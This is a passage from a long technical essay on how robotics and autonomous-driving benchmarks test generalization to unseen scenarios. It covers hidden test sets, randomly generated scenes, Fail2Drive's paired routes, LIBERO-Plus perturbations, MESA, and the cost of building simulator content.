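(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

This helps less in robotics, where n is small. Leaving out the constant factor, the error bound for 50 entries and 100 episodes is 44 percentage points, which guarantees almost nothing. With 10,000 episodes it is 11 points. The Ladder also can't remove the luck in a single score. In the earlier example, if the best score on the board were 50%, it would still publish the lucky 61% as 60%.

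The best-known check on this problem found less overfitting than many researchers had feared. Developers of image classifiers had tested their models for years on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models kept nearly the same ranking, and each point gained on the old test went with a gain of slightly more than one point on the new. If tuning had caused the fall, later models' gains should have been smaller on the new test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were a little harder.

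Robot benchmarks have less protection than ImageNet, whose standard test has 50,000 photographs. A robot benchmark may have a few hundred episodes, and its scenarios may closely match the training data. Recht and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume that every public leaderboard is worthless, but showing that a particular robot benchmark is sound would take a similar retest with new scenarios.

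### What each protection costs

The simplest protection is to ban training on the test scenarios, as *Fail2Drive* does with its public ones. Anyone can inspect public scenarios and repeat a result, but the organisers have to trust developers to follow the rule, and it doesn't stop developers from using the scenarios to tune their systems.

#### Hidden scenarios on a server

Organisers can instead keep the scenarios secret and run the policies themselves. For the CARLA Leaderboard, developers uploaded their self-driving software and a server drove it along secret routes. Each team had limited simulator time, which also limited tuning. The 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, on 50 simulated household tasks, reduced the number of policies the organisers had to run. Teams tested their own policies on public versions of the tasks, and the organisers ran only the leading entries on hidden versions. The winners,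 Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, reported a score of 26% on both, which suggests that they had not overfitted to the public versions, although the hidden versions used the same 50 tasks.

Running other people's software is expensive. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, an essay by a former organiser of the HomeRobot competition, describes how the competition's server ran submitted code in simulated homes that the organisers fully controlled. About 60 teams entered, and the organisers briefly tried three of the entries on a real robot. The essay notes that most current robotics leaderboards don't run submitted code, and that doing so greatly affects hosting costs. Keeping scenarios secret also makes it harder for developers to find out why their robot failed.

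If the scenarios stay the same, developers can gradually learn about them even when they are hidden on a server, because they can see from each published score which of their changes helped. Capping the number of entries slows this down, as does the Ladder, a leaderboard method that publishes a new score only when an entry clearly beats the team's previous best.

#### Scenes drawn at test time

A benchmark can do without a fixed test set. In November 2026, Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues proposed in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* that laboratories share a way of generating scenes and draw new ones when they test a robot. Their example uses a KALLAX shelf from IKEA with 12 compartments. A random generator leaves half of them empty and fills the rest from a pool of up to 82 inserts, such as doors and drawers. Each scene has a seed, a number that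 lets any laboratory reproduce the generator's choices, buy the parts and build the same shelf.

The cost is extra trials, because one robot may draw easier scenes than another. Let K be the number of scenes each robot faces and J the number of attempts at each task. Let σ² be the variance in a robot's true success rate from scene to scene, and B/J the variance left in a scene's score because attempts vary by chance. If the two robots share a fraction p of their scenes, the variance of the measured difference between them is approximately

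2[(1 − p)σ² + B/J]/K.

More attempts per scene reduce B/J but leave σ² alone. Only more scenes, or more shared scenes, reduce its effect.

For example, suppose success rates vary between scenes with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so σ² = 0.04, and B/J = 0.01. The laboratories want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 20 points at a significance level of 10%. Each robot then needs 16 scenes by Gläßer and colleagues' formula if the laboratories draw scenes separately, and 4 if they share them all. Sharing is safe if nobody knows the scenes until both robots are ready for testing. But if one robot is tested later, sharing means testing it on scenes that are already known, unless someone tests the earlier robot again on new ones.

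Gläßer and colleagues ran 568 trials with two robots, a Spot and a Stretch 3, in laboratories in two countries. Spot opened 88% of drawers and Stretch 64%. With only a few scenes, the order could reverse, since Spot scored 65% on one subset of its scenes and Stretch scored 71% on one of its own. Sharing half of the scenes reduced the smallest difference they could reliably detect from 23 points to 18. One person needed about three days to run 150 trials on Spot.

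The method also depends on honest reporting, because a laboratory could draw several sets of scenes and publish only its best result. That result could be high by luck, as with the 50 equal policies. Gläßer and colleagues therefore want a central service to record the scenes and results, and suggest that laboratories upload videos as proof.

Newly generated scenes prevent memorization, but they aren't necessarily out-of-distribution. The KALLAX generator is public, so developers can practise on as many of its shelves as they like. An out-of-distribution test would have to keep part of the generator secret, for example by leaving some types of door out of the public version.

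#### New tasks and a different kind of training data

In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated benchmark from NVIDIA that makes it easier to keep adding tasks. A language model receives a theme, such as "messy counter", and a catalogue of objects, and proposes a layout. A program works out exact positions, and a physics simulation checks whether anything falls or slides. If something does, the language model receives a description of the problem and tries again. This produces scenes in minutes, whereas the reconstruction methods that Yang and colleagues compare it with can take about an hour per scene. A similar process writes the tasks.

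A growing benchmark is harder to memorize, but scores from different versions aren't comparable unless the organizers test the old policies again. Automatic checks can also miss bad tasks. RoboLab's checks can confirm that a stack of plates is stable and that an orange fits in a bowl, but not that a robot can complete the task. The 120 tasks in the published benchmark were chosen by hand.

RoboLab also separates training from testing more sharply than LIBERO does. The policies in its main comparison learned from DROID, a dataset recorded on real robot arms, and had no training episodes from the simulator. The best policy, π0.5, completed 28.0% of its episodes, and the next best completed 15.5%. π0.5 had scored above 90% on LIBERO after training on LIBERO's demonstrations. The tasks also differ, so leakage can't account for the whole gap.

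Every test scenario in this design changes the task and also replaces real camera images with simulated ones, so a policy may fail because of the images alone. This is less of a worry because RoboLab's overall scores agree with those from real tests.

NVIDIA's staff run the tests for RoboLab's leaderboard. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* calls this close to a gold standard because developers can't submit their own results, but notes that few models get tested and that NVIDIA's newest model was at the top. Outsiders have to trust that NVIDIA kept the test tasks away from its own developers.

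#### Practice before the test

Some robots are meant to learn as they work, and a benchmark that allowed no practice would not measure that ability. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced AA-Robotics-Sim, which separates practice from the scored test. A general-purpose language model controls a simulated humanoid and gets five practice episodes for each of ten tasks, each in a new scene. It may keep only the notes and code it wrote. It is then scored on ten new scenes per task, starting each with a fresh copy of those files, so nothing it learns in one scored episode can help it in another.

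The scored scenes differ from the practice scenes in room, lighting, layout and task details. For example, a model that practised one melody on a toy piano has to play another. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Even after practice, no model ever got all the laundry into the washing machine. Practice and test use the same ten types of task, so the results show how well a model transfers what it learned to a new scene. Testing whether it can handle a new type of task would require keeping some types out of practice.

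### Whether "unseen" still means anything

These protections control access to a benchmark's scenarios, but organisers can't control all the data a large model was trained on. Pretraining data from the internet probably includes many examples of kitchens and IKEA shelves, and perhaps the benchmark's own code. One could therefore argue that calling a scenario "unseen" is either false or impossible to check.

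When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, the model scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned that earlier exposure to those vulnerabilities might have affected the result, so it built another version of the test dated June to August 2026. Developers of robot benchmarks can likewise create scenarios after a model's training data ends, but this doesn't help much if a new scenario closely copies an old one.

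A benchmark can withhold its own test scenarios, even if it can't keep models from training on other kitchens. Withholding them matters for general-purpose models too. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 70.8% of episodes on four humanoid tasks without demonstrations, and in 90.8% after studying demonstrations of those tasks. If pretraining had already made the tasks fully familiar, the demonstrations should have added little. Some of the gain may have come from learning to control that particular robot, which would also help on other tasks.

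The same researchers had the model control a robot in a new simulated apartment without any demonstrations. It kept pushing the handle of an unfamiliar tap instead of turning it, until the sink overflowed. The model's internet training data surely included text about taps, but that wasn't enough for it to operate this one. The researchers ran only a few such episodes and chose failures to describe, so the examples don't show how often such failures happen. They recommend that future benchmarks provide no demonstrations of the test tasks or scenes, let robots learn by exploring, and count the exploration time as part of the test.

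Organisers can't guarantee that models like these were never trained on anything similar to the test scenarios. When they call a scenario "unseen", they can say only that developers had no access to it before the test, and describe how it differs from the robot data they know about.

If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the robot has to send its camera images there, so the company obtains pictures of a hidden scenario the first time the model is tested on it. To make sure the next test is still on unseen scenarios, organisers need to create new ones or get the company to agree not to train on those images.

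## Building a controlled shift and measuring its effect

A hidden scenario can still be almost identical to the training data, so designers of out-of-distribution benchmarks must also change something on purpose. They must then separate the effect of that change from everything else that makes a scenario hard.

### CARNOVEL

CARNOVEL was one of the first closed-loop driving benchmarks made of unfamiliar scenes. Filos, Tigas and colleagues released it in 2020 with *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* They were unhappy with the CARLA Challenge, an existing benchmark that let developers train on the same traffic scenarios it tested, with changes only to the weather, the amount of traffic and the starting conditions. Two imitation-learning models, Learning by Cheating (LbC) and the Deep Imitative Model (DIM), had almost perfect success rates on the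 CARLA Challenge.

For CARNOVEL, every model learned from demonstrations that CARLA's rule-based autopilot had driven in a single town. The models then drove 27 routes: seven with oddly angled turns, four over hills, five through roundabouts and eleven through a busy town. Each had ten trials per route. Besides the success rate, Filos and colleagues proposed three measures:

- a detection score, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and its accidents and rule violations;
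- a recovery score, the share of manoeuvres a model completes in new scenes where models that ignore their own uncertainty fail;
- an adaptation score, the rise in success rate as an expert supplies more demonstrations during the test.

Their own planner, robust imitative planning (RIP), trains several copies of a model on different samples of the demonstrations. Given what the car senses, x, copy k rates a possible path y by log q_k(y | x), where q_k is how likely the copy considers it that the expert would take that path. If the copies' ratings of a path vary widely, the scene is probably unfamiliar. The cautious version of RIP chooses the path whose lowest rating is highest. Leaving out a term for reaching the destination, it picks

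y* = argmax_y min_k log q_k(y | x).

This planner succeeded in 42% of roundabout trials, compared with 20% for DIM and 8% for LbC. On hills, a version of RIP that averaged the ratings succeeded in 97.5% of trials, compared with 70% for DIM. Disagreement among RIP's copies also helped predict crashes four seconds ahead, whereas DIM's likelihood did not. When the disagreement passed a threshold, an adaptive version of RIP queried the autopilot for the correct path and was trained on it. Its success rate rose with more of these demonstrations.

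CARNOVEL showed that a model could score nearly perfectly on familiar scenarios and still drive very poorly on new ones. It was less useful for explaining low scores. A version of LbC that received the simulator's exact state failed every roundabout trial, but this may be because roundabouts are harder than ordinary junctions. The benchmark had no familiar version of each route for comparison. The recovery score covers only scenes that other models fail, so it changes with the choice of those models.

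### Pairing each shifted route with an ordinary one

Fail2Drive, released in April 2026, supplies the familiar comparison that CARNOVEL lacked, through its 100 pairs of routes. Gerstenecker and colleagues sort its 17 classes of scenario into four categories:

- Robustness: something unusual is present but the car should drive on as normal, for example past a construction site in the opposite lane or a picture of a child on a bus stop.
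- Lateral control: the car has to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, or a familiar one in an unusual position.
- Longitudinal control: the car has to slow down or stop for an unfamiliar reason, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian, or a car that brakes without brake lights.
- Behaviour: the car has to do something that CARLA's training data rarely demonstrate, such as waiting at a blocked road.

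They ran seven learned models on every route with three random seeds and averaged the results.

Fail2Drive takes its two main metrics from an earlier CARLA benchmark, Bench2Drive. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives the formula for the Driving Score (DS) over n routes:

DS = (1/n) Σ_i RC_i × Π_j p_ij.

RC_i is the percentage of route i that the car completes, and p_ij is the penalty factor for its j-th infraction on that route. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. The Success Rate (SR) is the percentage of routes that the car completes without any infraction. A car that finishes a route but hits one vehicle gets a DS of 60 and does not count as a success.

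Gerstenecker and colleagues combine the two in a harmonic mean,

HM = 2 × DS × SR/(DS + SR),

which is zero whenever a model has no successes, however much partial credit it has earned.

The size of the generalization gap depends on which score is used. SimLingo's SR falls by 24.3 percentage points (30.6%). Its DS falls less, from 82.6 to 71.7 (13.2%), because DS gives partial credit. If scores on the other routes stayed the same, each route that turned from success to failure lost about 10.9/0.243 ≈ 45 DS points, roughly the penalty for one collision. SimLingo's HM falls from 80.9 to 62.2 (23.1%). Across all seven models, SR falls by an average of 22.8% and HM by 16.3%.

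#### Small falls from low scores

The DS of the older model TCP was already low and fell by less than 1% under the shift. A car that already drives into a familiar obstacle will often drive into an unfamiliar one and receive the same penalty, so the shift has no measurable effect. The category results support this explanation. In the lateral category, TCP's HM was about 6 on both ordinary and shifted routes, which left little room for a drop, but in the behaviour category its HM fell by 30.6%.

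Low scores can also produce large relative changes that mean little. UniAD's HM in the lateral category rose by 84.2% under the shift, but only from about 7 to 13. Even for models with higher scores, the relative gap can mislead if it is reported alone. TCP and HiP-AD, a model that uses six cameras, have nearly the same relative gap in SR (19.7% and 19.8%), but HiP-AD succeeds on 56.7% of shifted routes and TCP on 31.4%.

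### What the driving models had learned

Gerstenecker and colleagues analysed four models closely: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. The models' average HM fell by 53.6% in the behaviour category, 33.6% in the lateral category, 7.2% in the longitudinal category and about 4% in the robustness category.

The large fall in the behaviour category is partly due to how the routes are paired. When the shifted route has a blocked road, a wall or pedestrians walking in the lane, the ordinary route is the same road with nothing on it. The gap therefore includes the effect of a new task as well as that of an unfamiliar sight. In the lateral category, the ordinary route already contains an obstacle that the car has to steer around, so the 33.6% figure is a cleaner measure of unfamiliarity. The rule-based expert succeeds on nearly all the shifted routes in both categories, so they are solvable.

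On the fully blocked road, the car has to stop and wait 60 seconds until the obstacle disappears. TransFuser++, which has a laser scanner (LiDAR) as well as a camera, lost 26.7% of its HM there, the least of the four models. PlanT 2.0 lost the most, at 69.5%. It receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so a failure to perceive the obstacle can't explain this result. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting to the sizes and places of objects in the training data.

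All four models failed when a large wall blocked the road, and their HM fell from around 100 to zero. On four of the five wall routes, the wall carries a photograph of a road. SimLingo adjusted its planned path to follow the road in the photograph and identified a vehicle there. The photograph can't be the only reason for the failures, because an HM of zero means that no model succeeded on the fifth route either, where the wall is plain brick. PlanT 2.0 also failed, although it doesn't use camera images.

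The construction sites are better evidence of what the models respond to, because the designers removed one cue at a time and left the site in the road:

- When they removed the main warning sign, TransFuser++ fell from an HM of 33 to zero, and SimLingo fell from 76 to 56.
- When they removed the traffic cones and kept the sign, PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to zero.

These models had apparently learned to change lanes in response to a sign or a row of cones, rather than to something occupying the lane. The same habit can cause unnecessary reactions, as when PlanT 2.0 swerved around a mailbox that was on the centre line but not in its way, probably because small objects in that position resemble the cones at a CARLA construction site.

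Results in the longitudinal scenarios are more encouraging. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ often braked for deer and zebras, which their detectors tended to label as pedestrians, but were more likely to miss pigs and crocodiles. Three of the four models handled stickers or snow on stop signs. SimLingo still recognised the signs, but its stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios because it stopped too far from the line, which CARLA counts as an infraction.

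The 100 pairs are divided among 17 scenario classes, or about six pairs each, so the results for any single class come from few routes. An HM of exactly zero for one altered construction site may come from only one or two routes. The case for learned shortcuts is convincing because the results agree across several classes, especially for PlanT 2.0.

### Newer driving models

Later models score considerably higher on Fail2Drive. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects results for several of them and adds results for its own method, also called BLUE. The method adds a small network to SimLingo that decides whether the model should write a description of the scene before acting or act directly.

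| Model | SR, ordinary routes | SR, shifted routes | Relative gap in SR | HM, shifted routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% | 62.2 |
| BLUE | 84.0% | 59.0% | 29.8% | 65.6 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% | 64.8 |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% | 67.5 |
| TransFuser v6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 24.3% | 74.8 |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | 17.6% | 74.9 |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | 21.1% | 78.3 |
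| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% | 94.6 |

BLUE drives better than SimLingo on both kinds of route, but the relative gap between its two scores is almost the same as SimLingo's, so it seems to be better at driving in general but no more adaptable. TransFuser v6, which *LEAD* (2026) introduced as a successor to TransFuser++, gained 14.8 percentage points on ordinary routes and 9.6 on shifted ones. The best model, BridgeDrive, is within 2 points of the expert on ordinary routes but more than 20 points behind on shifted ones, so testing only familiar scenarios would make it look nearly as good as the expert.

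*AutoAgent0* (2026) improves the scores without retraining the driving model. It adds a second system that builds its own picture of the scene, checks each planned path against fixed rules, and looks for another manoeuvre if every plan fails. A vision-language model chooses among basic manoeuvres such as braking, creeping forward, going around and reversing. The added system raised the DS, SR and HM of all three driving models tested, and DS rose more on shifted routes than on ordinary ones. It nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals. Some routes that had ended in a crash now ended with the car standing still, which is safer but still counts as a failure.

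This result supports the view that the models lacked a fallback for situations they couldn't handle. It is weaker evidence about shifts that nobody has anticipated. For Fail2Drive, the developers added separately trained detectors for pedestrians and static obstacles, and reversing or going around an obstacle is what many of its scenarios require. *AutoAgent0* also compares runtime monitors on only 160 of the 200 routes, because its developers used the other 40 for calibration. Once developers calibrate on some of a benchmark's routes, the rest no longer test wholly unfamiliar kinds of scenario.

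### Seven ways to alter a manipulation task

The equivalent for robot arms is to change one aspect of a familiar task. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,030 altered versions of LIBERO's household tasks. It varies seven factors: the camera's position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the noise in the images, and the layout of the objects. For example, it may move the camera up to twice as far from the scene, or add objects from a set of 416 that the policy has never seen.

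Policies usually train only on standard LIBERO before being tested on the altered tasks. The first two policies in the table, π0 and a version of OpenVLA-OFT (an improved OpenVLA) trained on all four LIBERO suites together, come from the original study. The third is ABot-M0, a newer VLA model. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained and tested their own version of it in *RoboSeed*, and it succeeded in 96.8% of standard LIBERO episodes. The last column instead gives results for OpenVLA-OFT after Fei and colleagues trained it further on more than 20,000 demonstrations of altered tasks.

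| Altered factor | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT (all-suite version) | ABot-M0 | OpenVLA-OFT after training on altered tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 13.8% | 55.6% | 65.7% | 92.8% |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.0% | 21.7% | 60.8% | 30.3% |
| Instruction wording | 58.8% | 81.0% | 83.9% | 85.8% |
| Lighting | 85.0% | 92.7% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Background | 81.4% | 91.0% | 94.1% | 93.9% |
| Image noise | 79.0% | 78.6% | 90.2% | 89.3% |
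| Object layout | 68.9% | 68.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% |
| All tasks | 53.6% | 67.9% | 80.0% | 79.5% |

The two policies with the highest totals, ABot-M0 and the retrained OpenVLA-OFT, differ by half a point overall, but ABot-M0 is twice as likely to succeed when the arm starts in an unusual pose. A developer choosing between them would need the scores for each factor. The retrained policy's 92.8% on camera position is not directly comparable to the other camera scores, because moved cameras were no longer out-of-distribution for it.

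Progress has been quick even without such training. In the original study, no policy trained only on standard LIBERO exceeded 69.6% overall. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) reported 77.3% for a policy that reuses its internal reasoning from earlier successes, 4.1 points above the same kind of policy without that memory. ABot-M0's score is only slightly higher, at 80.0%.

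#### Passing by ignoring the input

A policy can keep its score under a shift because it ignores the input that changed. OpenVLA-OFT lost little when Fei and colleagues reworded its instructions, so they removed the instructions altogether. Its success rate on the tasks that involve picking up different objects barely changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, it nearly always failed. LIBERO-PRO had shown the same behavior. A test of rewording should therefore be paired with one in which a new instruction requires a new action.

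Fail2Drive has the same problem in its robustness category, where a car that never reacted to anything at the roadside would do very well. The other three categories guard against this by including objects that the car must react to.

A policy can also withstand a shift by using inputs that the shift leaves unchanged. LIBERO-Plus moves the external camera but leaves the one on the robot's wrist where it was. When Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with the external camera moved, a version without the wrist camera scored 10.4%, compared with 56.4% for the standard version, which has both cameras. The wrist camera also helps when lighting changes. When they blacked out the external view completely, three policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of episodes.

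#### How large a change to make

In the table, changing the arm's starting pose has a larger effect than changing the lighting, but the sizes of the two changes can't be compared because joint movement and brightness have no common unit. If the designers had moved the arm less and dimmed the lights more, the order could have reversed. Fei and colleagues also filtered the tasks and graded their difficulty by how well four existing policies did on them, so the scores depend partly on which policies were available in 2025.

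Testing each change at several strengths can reveal differences between policies that a single strength would miss. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied 22 disturbances to LIBERO tasks at three strengths each, and compared every disturbed episode with a clean one that had the same task and random seed. Seven policies succeeded in 79% to 97% of clean episodes but in only 40% to 63% of disturbed ones. OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5% of its clean success rate under mild motion blur but only 2.2% under strong blur. Another policy, TBD-VLA, kept about 68% at every strength of blur, so the two would have looked fairly similar if the benchmark had used only mild blur.

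Chen and colleagues also disturbed things that LIBERO-Plus does not, including the robot's sense of its own position and the commands sent to its motors. Delaying the commands hurt every policy more than dropping some of them. Their overall score weights all 22 disturbances equally. Ten affect vision and only two affect the physical surroundings, so the score mostly favors policies that can cope with bad images, and a different mix of disturbances could change the ranking.

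### Separate axes of generalization in MESA

Moving a camera or dimming the lights leaves the task itself unchanged. Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, in *MESA*, concentrate on what the robot has to do and with which objects. Policies train on 70 simulated tabletop tasks, with 100 demonstrations of each, and then face four separate kinds of novelty:

- familiar tasks with an object in a part of the workspace where it never appeared in training;
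- familiar tasks with a new example of a familiar object, such as a different apple;
- new combinations of familiar steps;
- tasks with categories of object that were absent from the training data.

π0.5 was the best of the seven policies in the study. It succeeded in 62.8% of episodes on the 70 training tasks and in 68.6% with objects in new places. This seems to suggest that moving the objects made the tasks easier. In fact, the ten tasks in the test of new places were easier than average to begin with. On the same ten tasks with objects in familiar places, π0.5 scored 73.0%, so the shift cost it 4.4 points. Without a matched comparison, the cost would have looked like a gain. GR00T-N1.6, another pretrained policy, fell from 46.0% to 23.2% on the same pair of tests.

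New examples of familiar objects lowered π0.5's score from 65.6% to 55.4%. The model scored 46.7% on new combinations of steps and 26.4% on new object categories. Those two tests have no matched familiar version, so harder tasks may explain some of the drop from 62.8%.

MESA also deals with policies that ignore their instructions. Every scene contains objects for several possible tasks, so a policy can't work out what to do from the image alone. Wilcox and colleagues then calculate a language-following rate,

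L = S/(S + D),

where S is the share of episodes in which the policy completes the requested task and D is the share in which it fails that task but completes another one. For π0.5, L was 87.6% on the training tasks and 44.1% with new categories of object. With S at 26.4%, this implies that D was about 33%. The policy therefore completed the wrong task more often than the right one, which means that it could still move objects competently but often didn't connect the new word with the right object. A success rate alone would not distinguish this from clumsy handling.

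Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10 to 100 per task raised π0.5's success rate on the training tasks from 53.5% to 62.8% but lowered it on new categories from 32.1% to 26.4%. Adding demonstrations of 736 other tasks made almost no difference on average.

### Who chooses the shifts

Designers choose every shift in these benchmarks, which Sinha and colleagues also disliked about the crude tests of 2022. One could object that the benchmarks measure how well a robot handles the benchmark designers' ideas, some of which are contrived, such as a wall with a life-size photograph of a road on it, which few drivers will ever meet. The choice can also reflect what the designers already know. Gerstenecker and colleagues, who built PlanT 2.0, had found in earlier open-loop tests that it was sensitive to traffic cones before they included altered construction sites in Fail2Drive.

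The overall result also depends on the mix of scenarios. PlanT 2.0's HM falls by 59.7% in the behaviour category and by 6.2% in the longitudinal category, so its overall fall could have been almost anything between those figures with a different mix of the two. The 16.3% average fall across the seven models is therefore not an estimate of how much worse a car would drive in a new city, because that would require knowing how often each situation occurs there.

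Gerstenecker and colleagues reply that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in the real world. They do not claim that their results transfer directly to real roads, and they accept that no test can cover every rare situation. Their reply is convincing for a scenario such as hay bales blocking the road. If a car drives into them in simulation, its developer has good reason to doubt that it can handle obstacles in general, even if hay bales are rare on real roads.

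The reply is weaker for the photograph wall, since a car could be safe on every real road and still fail that test, perhaps because of a quirk of CARLA's graphics. "Necessary" is too strong a word for any single scenario of this kind, though a model that fails many different ones has probably not learned what an obstacle is. The objection is therefore stronger against the overall score than against the diagnoses. The altered construction sites may well have targeted a known weakness, but they still showed that a model with exact object positions would drive into a construction site once its cones were gone.

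### Shifts that arrive together

A benchmark that changes one thing at a time makes failures easier to explain, but real changes often come in groups. When a household robot moves to a new kitchen, the lighting, background and layout all change at once, and its camera may have shifted in transit. A policy that succeeds under each change alone may fail when they are combined.

Testing one factor at a time can miss a failure when either of two cues is enough for a policy to act correctly. Suppose a car changes lanes if it detects a warning sign or a row of cones. Removing only the sign or only the cones has no effect, because the other cue remains. The car would get a perfect score on both single-factor tests but crash at a site that had neither cue.

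Fei and colleagues looked for such interactions by running OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, using 2,000 trials for each condition. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with no change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one change each, and s₁₁ the rate with both. They treated the four conditions as equally common, took only the successful episodes, and calculated the covariance between the presence of one change and the presence of the other. This covariance is negative when

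s₁₁/s₀₀ < (s₁₀/s₀₀) × (s₀₁/s₀₀),

that is, when the share of successes that survives both changes is smaller than the product of the shares that survive each one.

For example, if a policy succeeds in 90% of unaltered episodes and in 60% under either change alone, each change cuts the success rate to two thirds of its original value. If the effects were independent, the success rate under both changes would be 90% × 2/3 × 2/3 = 40%. A measured rate of 20% would mean that each change does more harm when the other is present.

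Fei and colleagues found consistently negative covariance for the pairs they tested, so the combinations were harder than the single-factor results predicted. The finding comes from one policy and depends on multiplying the effects. Adding the two 30-point losses in the example would instead predict a score of 30%, so a result of 30% would count as a negative interaction if the effects are multiplied but as no interaction if they are added. Under either rule, the robot would score well below 60% when both changes occur, even though it scores 60% with each change alone.

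Testing every combination of factors is often impractical. Seven factors that are each either altered or not give 2⁷ = 128 conditions. If each factor has five strengths plus an unaltered setting, there are 6⁷, or about 280,000. Designers can test all 21 pairs of factors at one strength, as Fei and colleagues did for a smaller set, but they would miss a failure that requires three changes at once.

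## Why hand-built simulators resist new situations

To test whether a driving model brakes for a crocodile, Gerstenecker and colleagues needed a crocodile that CARLA could draw, animate and detect collisions with, but CARLA had none. Sinha and colleagues blamed crude tests on this kind of work and on the effort of building a robot that is reliable in ordinary conditions.

### The parts of a simulated scenario

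A hand-built simulator contains only what someone has modelled or programmed. Fail2Drive shows which parts of a scenario a new situation can affect.

| Part | What it covers | What Fail2Drive's designers did |
|---|---|---|
| Map | roads, markings, buildings, pavements | used a CARLA town and removed one painted STOP marking |
| Objects | shapes, surfaces and animations | added 17 animals, four walls, five altered stop signs and three flat pictures |
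| Agent behaviour | how other road users move, and when | wrote 17 new classes of scenario, many by adding settings to old ones |
| Sensors | what cameras and laser scanners record | kept CARLA's |
| Physics | how things move and collide | kept CARLA's |
| Success check | rules that decide whether an episode succeeded | kept those of Bench2Drive |

Making a new map for the CARLA simulator takes several programs. In the tutorial in CARLA's *Content authoring*, developers first build the simulator from its source code, which takes four hours or more and about 130 GB of disk space, according to CARLA's *Linux build*. They then draw the roads in either RoadRunner, which is commercial, or a free alternative. They can't change the layout after exporting it, so they have to return to the drawing program to move a junction. Each traffic light needs an invisible box around the stretch of road it controls.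 Pedestrians' paths come from the pavements and crossings in the map file, according to CARLA's *Add a new map*, so simulating people who walk down the middle of a lane takes extra work.

Moving to a newer simulator doesn't always help. The CARLA dataset CarlAnomaly uses an older version of the simulator because the new one supported only two maps, and the older version still needed patching, according to the dataset's *About the Project*.

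A new object needs a 3D shape, a colour texture, and images that specify how rough or metallic each part of its surface is. An animal also needs realistic movement. If a robot arm will handle the object, the designer also has to supply its mass, friction and collision shape, which is usually a simplified version of the visible shape. Soft objects are harder to simulate. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that someone has to measure a particular sponge's stiffness, damping and friction before the simulated forces on it can be trusted.

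Hand-built simulators control agents with programs, which can have bugs. According to CARLA's release notes, its scenario software, ScenarioRunner, once had vehicles that moved faster than intended in one scenario and debris that floated above the road in another. A driving model tested on either scenario would have faced a situation nobody meant to create, and its score would not have shown this.

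Every simulated sensor also has to respond correctly to anything new in the scene. If a wall carries a photograph of a road, a camera should record the road and a laser scanner should measure a flat surface. Adding fog requires modelling its effect on both sensors.

A success check written for familiar situations can be wrong in new ones. On Fail2Drive's blocked road, a car that rightly stopped would never complete its route if the obstacle stayed there. Removing the obstacle after a minute lets the car continue, so the usual score still works. Checks can also be too lenient. In an example from NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment*, a robot told to put all the plastic bottles in a bin also put in an orange, and technically succeeded.

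Changing one part of a scene can require changing another. When Fail2Drive's designers altered stop signs, they also removed the "STOP" marking from the road, because the altered signs would have tested very little if the car could still read it.

### The Fail2Drive toolbox and its solvability check

The Fail2Drive toolbox includes the modified version of CARLA and lets other researchers build scenarios without editing the simulator's core code. They can set the position and angle of a parked car, remove parts of a construction site, or build an obstacle out of any CARLA objects. Gerstenecker and colleagues also provide a web page where users drag cones, barriers, food carts and chairs onto a road, and a place to share the results.

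This makes new arrangements easy to create, but somebody still has to model any object that CARLA lacks. Using existing objects also makes failures easier to diagnose. Many of the new obstacles came from the same source as CARLA's own, so when a driving model hits one, an unfamiliar graphical style is less likely to be the cause.

A new scenario may be impossible, for example because an obstacle leaves no room to pass. Fail2Drive checks for this with a privileged expert, an extended version of the existing rule-based driver PDMLite. The expert succeeds in 95.3% of runs on the shifted routes and 97.0% on the ordinary ones, or about 14 and 9 failures per 300 runs, so impossible scenarios can explain very little of the learned models' losses.

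If the expert completes a scenario, that proves a solution exists, but a failure may only mean that the expert's rules are inadequate. The expert also doesn't rely on cameras, so it might still stop in time for an obstacle that a camera couldn't show until it was too late to brake. Each new behaviour may also require new rules for the expert, which adds to the work of building the scenario.

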